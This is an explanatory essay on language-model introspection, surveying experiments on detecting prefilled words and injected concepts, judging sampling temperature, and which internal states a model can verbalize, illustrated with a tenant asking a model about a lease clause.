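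Such an estimate is useful when someone inserts an unlikely word. Suppose an experimenter prefills half of all replies with a word chosen at random from a list of 50, so each listed word has a 0.02 chance of appearing in a prefilled reply. If the model would have written "bread" with probability 0.001, the chance that a reply of "bread" is a prefill is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001), or about 95 percent. For "picture", which the model would have written with probability 0.6, the chance is only about 3 percent. By the same reasoning, when the model's own sampler draws a very unlikely word, the model should infer, wrongly, that someone else probably inserted it.

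### Noticing an inserted concept

In a different test, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it could not learn the concept from its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The Claude models in regular use raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not simply make the model more agreeable, since it did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, when the same patterns were injected.

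Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable. He used only a few prompt wordings, and models never encounter injected patterns in training. A pattern may also mean something to the model besides the word he intended. He counted a self-report as introspective only if it was accurate, depended on the state it described and did not rely on the model's own output. He also thought introspection requires the model to represent the state internally as its own, but he did not demonstrate such a representation directly. The effects for injected thoughts and for prefilled words peaked in different layers, which suggests the model uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

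Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The experiment altered only the model's processing of the first turn, so any later detection had to depend on results stored from that turn. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on 821 concepts. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples.

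*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but questions whether they represent their own states when they do so. They may just respond to an irregularity and report it, as a driver can notice that something is wrong with her car without knowing that the problem is a tyre. On this reading, a model that disowned "bread" may have registered only that something did not fit, and need not have known what it would have said instead.

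Fine-tuning greatly improves performance. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained a model that, on concepts not used in that training, detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of the concepts, with no false alarms. The paper takes this as evidence that ordinary models have more of this ability than they normally show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task. Each explanation could be true of different models. The results show that a network can learn to make such reports, but they do not show that an ordinary chatbot's account of its choices has the same basis.

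### Guessing how random it was

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini models how random their choices were. When asked only to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged the temperature low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged the temperature high.

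Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They do not apply that label to a Gemini model's description of how it wrote a poem. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, so it was probably imitating how people describe writing. They used the temperature examples to clarify the concept of introspection and did not measure how often the model was right.

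Song and colleagues tested whether two GPT models and two Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged the temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They apparently based their judgments on the style the user had asked for.

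In a second study, Song and colleagues used only sentences from the lower and upper ends of the range. They compared a model's judgment of its own temperature with the judgments of other models that saw the request and the sentence. Neither did better than guessing. This is good evidence against privileged access to temperature in those models. It does not show that style is always a poor guide, since the sentences may have varied too little with temperature for anyone to tell. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its outputs varied more than those of a later version.

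The sampler applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network cannot detect the setting directly. In principle, it could infer the setting by comparing the probabilities it computed with the words the sampler drew, but this would take far more text than a short sentence. If "large" has probability 0.6 at T = 1, it has probability 0.69 at T = 0.5. The model would need about 113 such choices for this difference to be twice the typical sampling error. A model that could infer the temperature this way might meet Song and colleagues' standard, because it would be reusing probabilities that an outsider would have to compute again.

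The tenant needs to know only whether this verdict was close, not the temperature. A model can find that out without examining its own activity. Comșa and Shanahan mention a method by Lin and colleagues that generates several answers to the same question and measures how similar they are. A model could do this without showing the user, then report that its answers disagreed. This would fit Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection but not Song and colleagues', because the tenant could learn the same thing by asking the question repeatedly herself.

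### What a model can put into words

Some of the information that guides a model's writing may never appear in its reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its tendency to write each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to pick out activity that generally makes the model ready to use a word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

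Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), in which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that these reportable states account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity. They describe an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its reportable representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The participants who steered a stylus sideways while believing they had moved it straight ahead showed a similar gap between what they did and what they reported.

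Models also track how many characters they have written in a line, which helps them decide when to start a new one. The lens does not normally find this count among the reportable states, but it does when a task requires the count. A model might likewise use information about a word choice without being ready to report it until someone asks. However, nobody in these studies asked whether a model had only narrowly chosen "large" over "big". The lens finds words that a model is ready to say, so it could show both adjectives without showing that the model represents them as nearly tied.

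A model may also omit something it could report. When researchers prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, the lens picked up the word "BUT", although the model did not then object. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors discuss this result in the same collection and call it striking. The result means that a model's failure to object to a prefill is weak evidence that it did not register a conflict.

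Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence that models have a privileged set of reportable states, but are not convinced that these form a unified system. They add that the lens works with single tokens, whereas many concepts take several. In a separate commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, though he expects the method to miss important states and produce many false positives.

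### Answering for a draw

Suppose the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, then told the tenant that yes, she must pay for the survey. If she asks whether it meant to say that, it may say it did, because the answer fits its earlier activity well enough. If the sampler had drawn "No", the model could have said it meant that instead. In either case, she couldn't tell from its reply that the answer had depended on a random draw. Lindsey's test detects words that the model was very unlikely to write, but here both answers were likely.

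She would do better to ask before the draw, if the model can report what it has settled. An accurate prediction would then be that it was somewhat more likely to tell her to pay. Naphade and colleagues' results suggest that some models can make such estimates, at least when a question has two possible answers. But if she then asks for the verdict in the same conversation, the model will read its own prediction and may be more likely to follow it, so the prediction could help to settle the verdict.

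The choice between "large" and "big" is different, because nothing the tenant cares about depends on it. If she asks why the model chose "large", it may give a sensible reason for keeping the word, but that reason cannot explain why the sampler drew "large" this time, since it could have drawn either word from the network's output.

For the verdict, the model could answer the question 20 times and tell her that 12 of the answers were that she must pay. That split would give her a good reason to read clause 12 herself.
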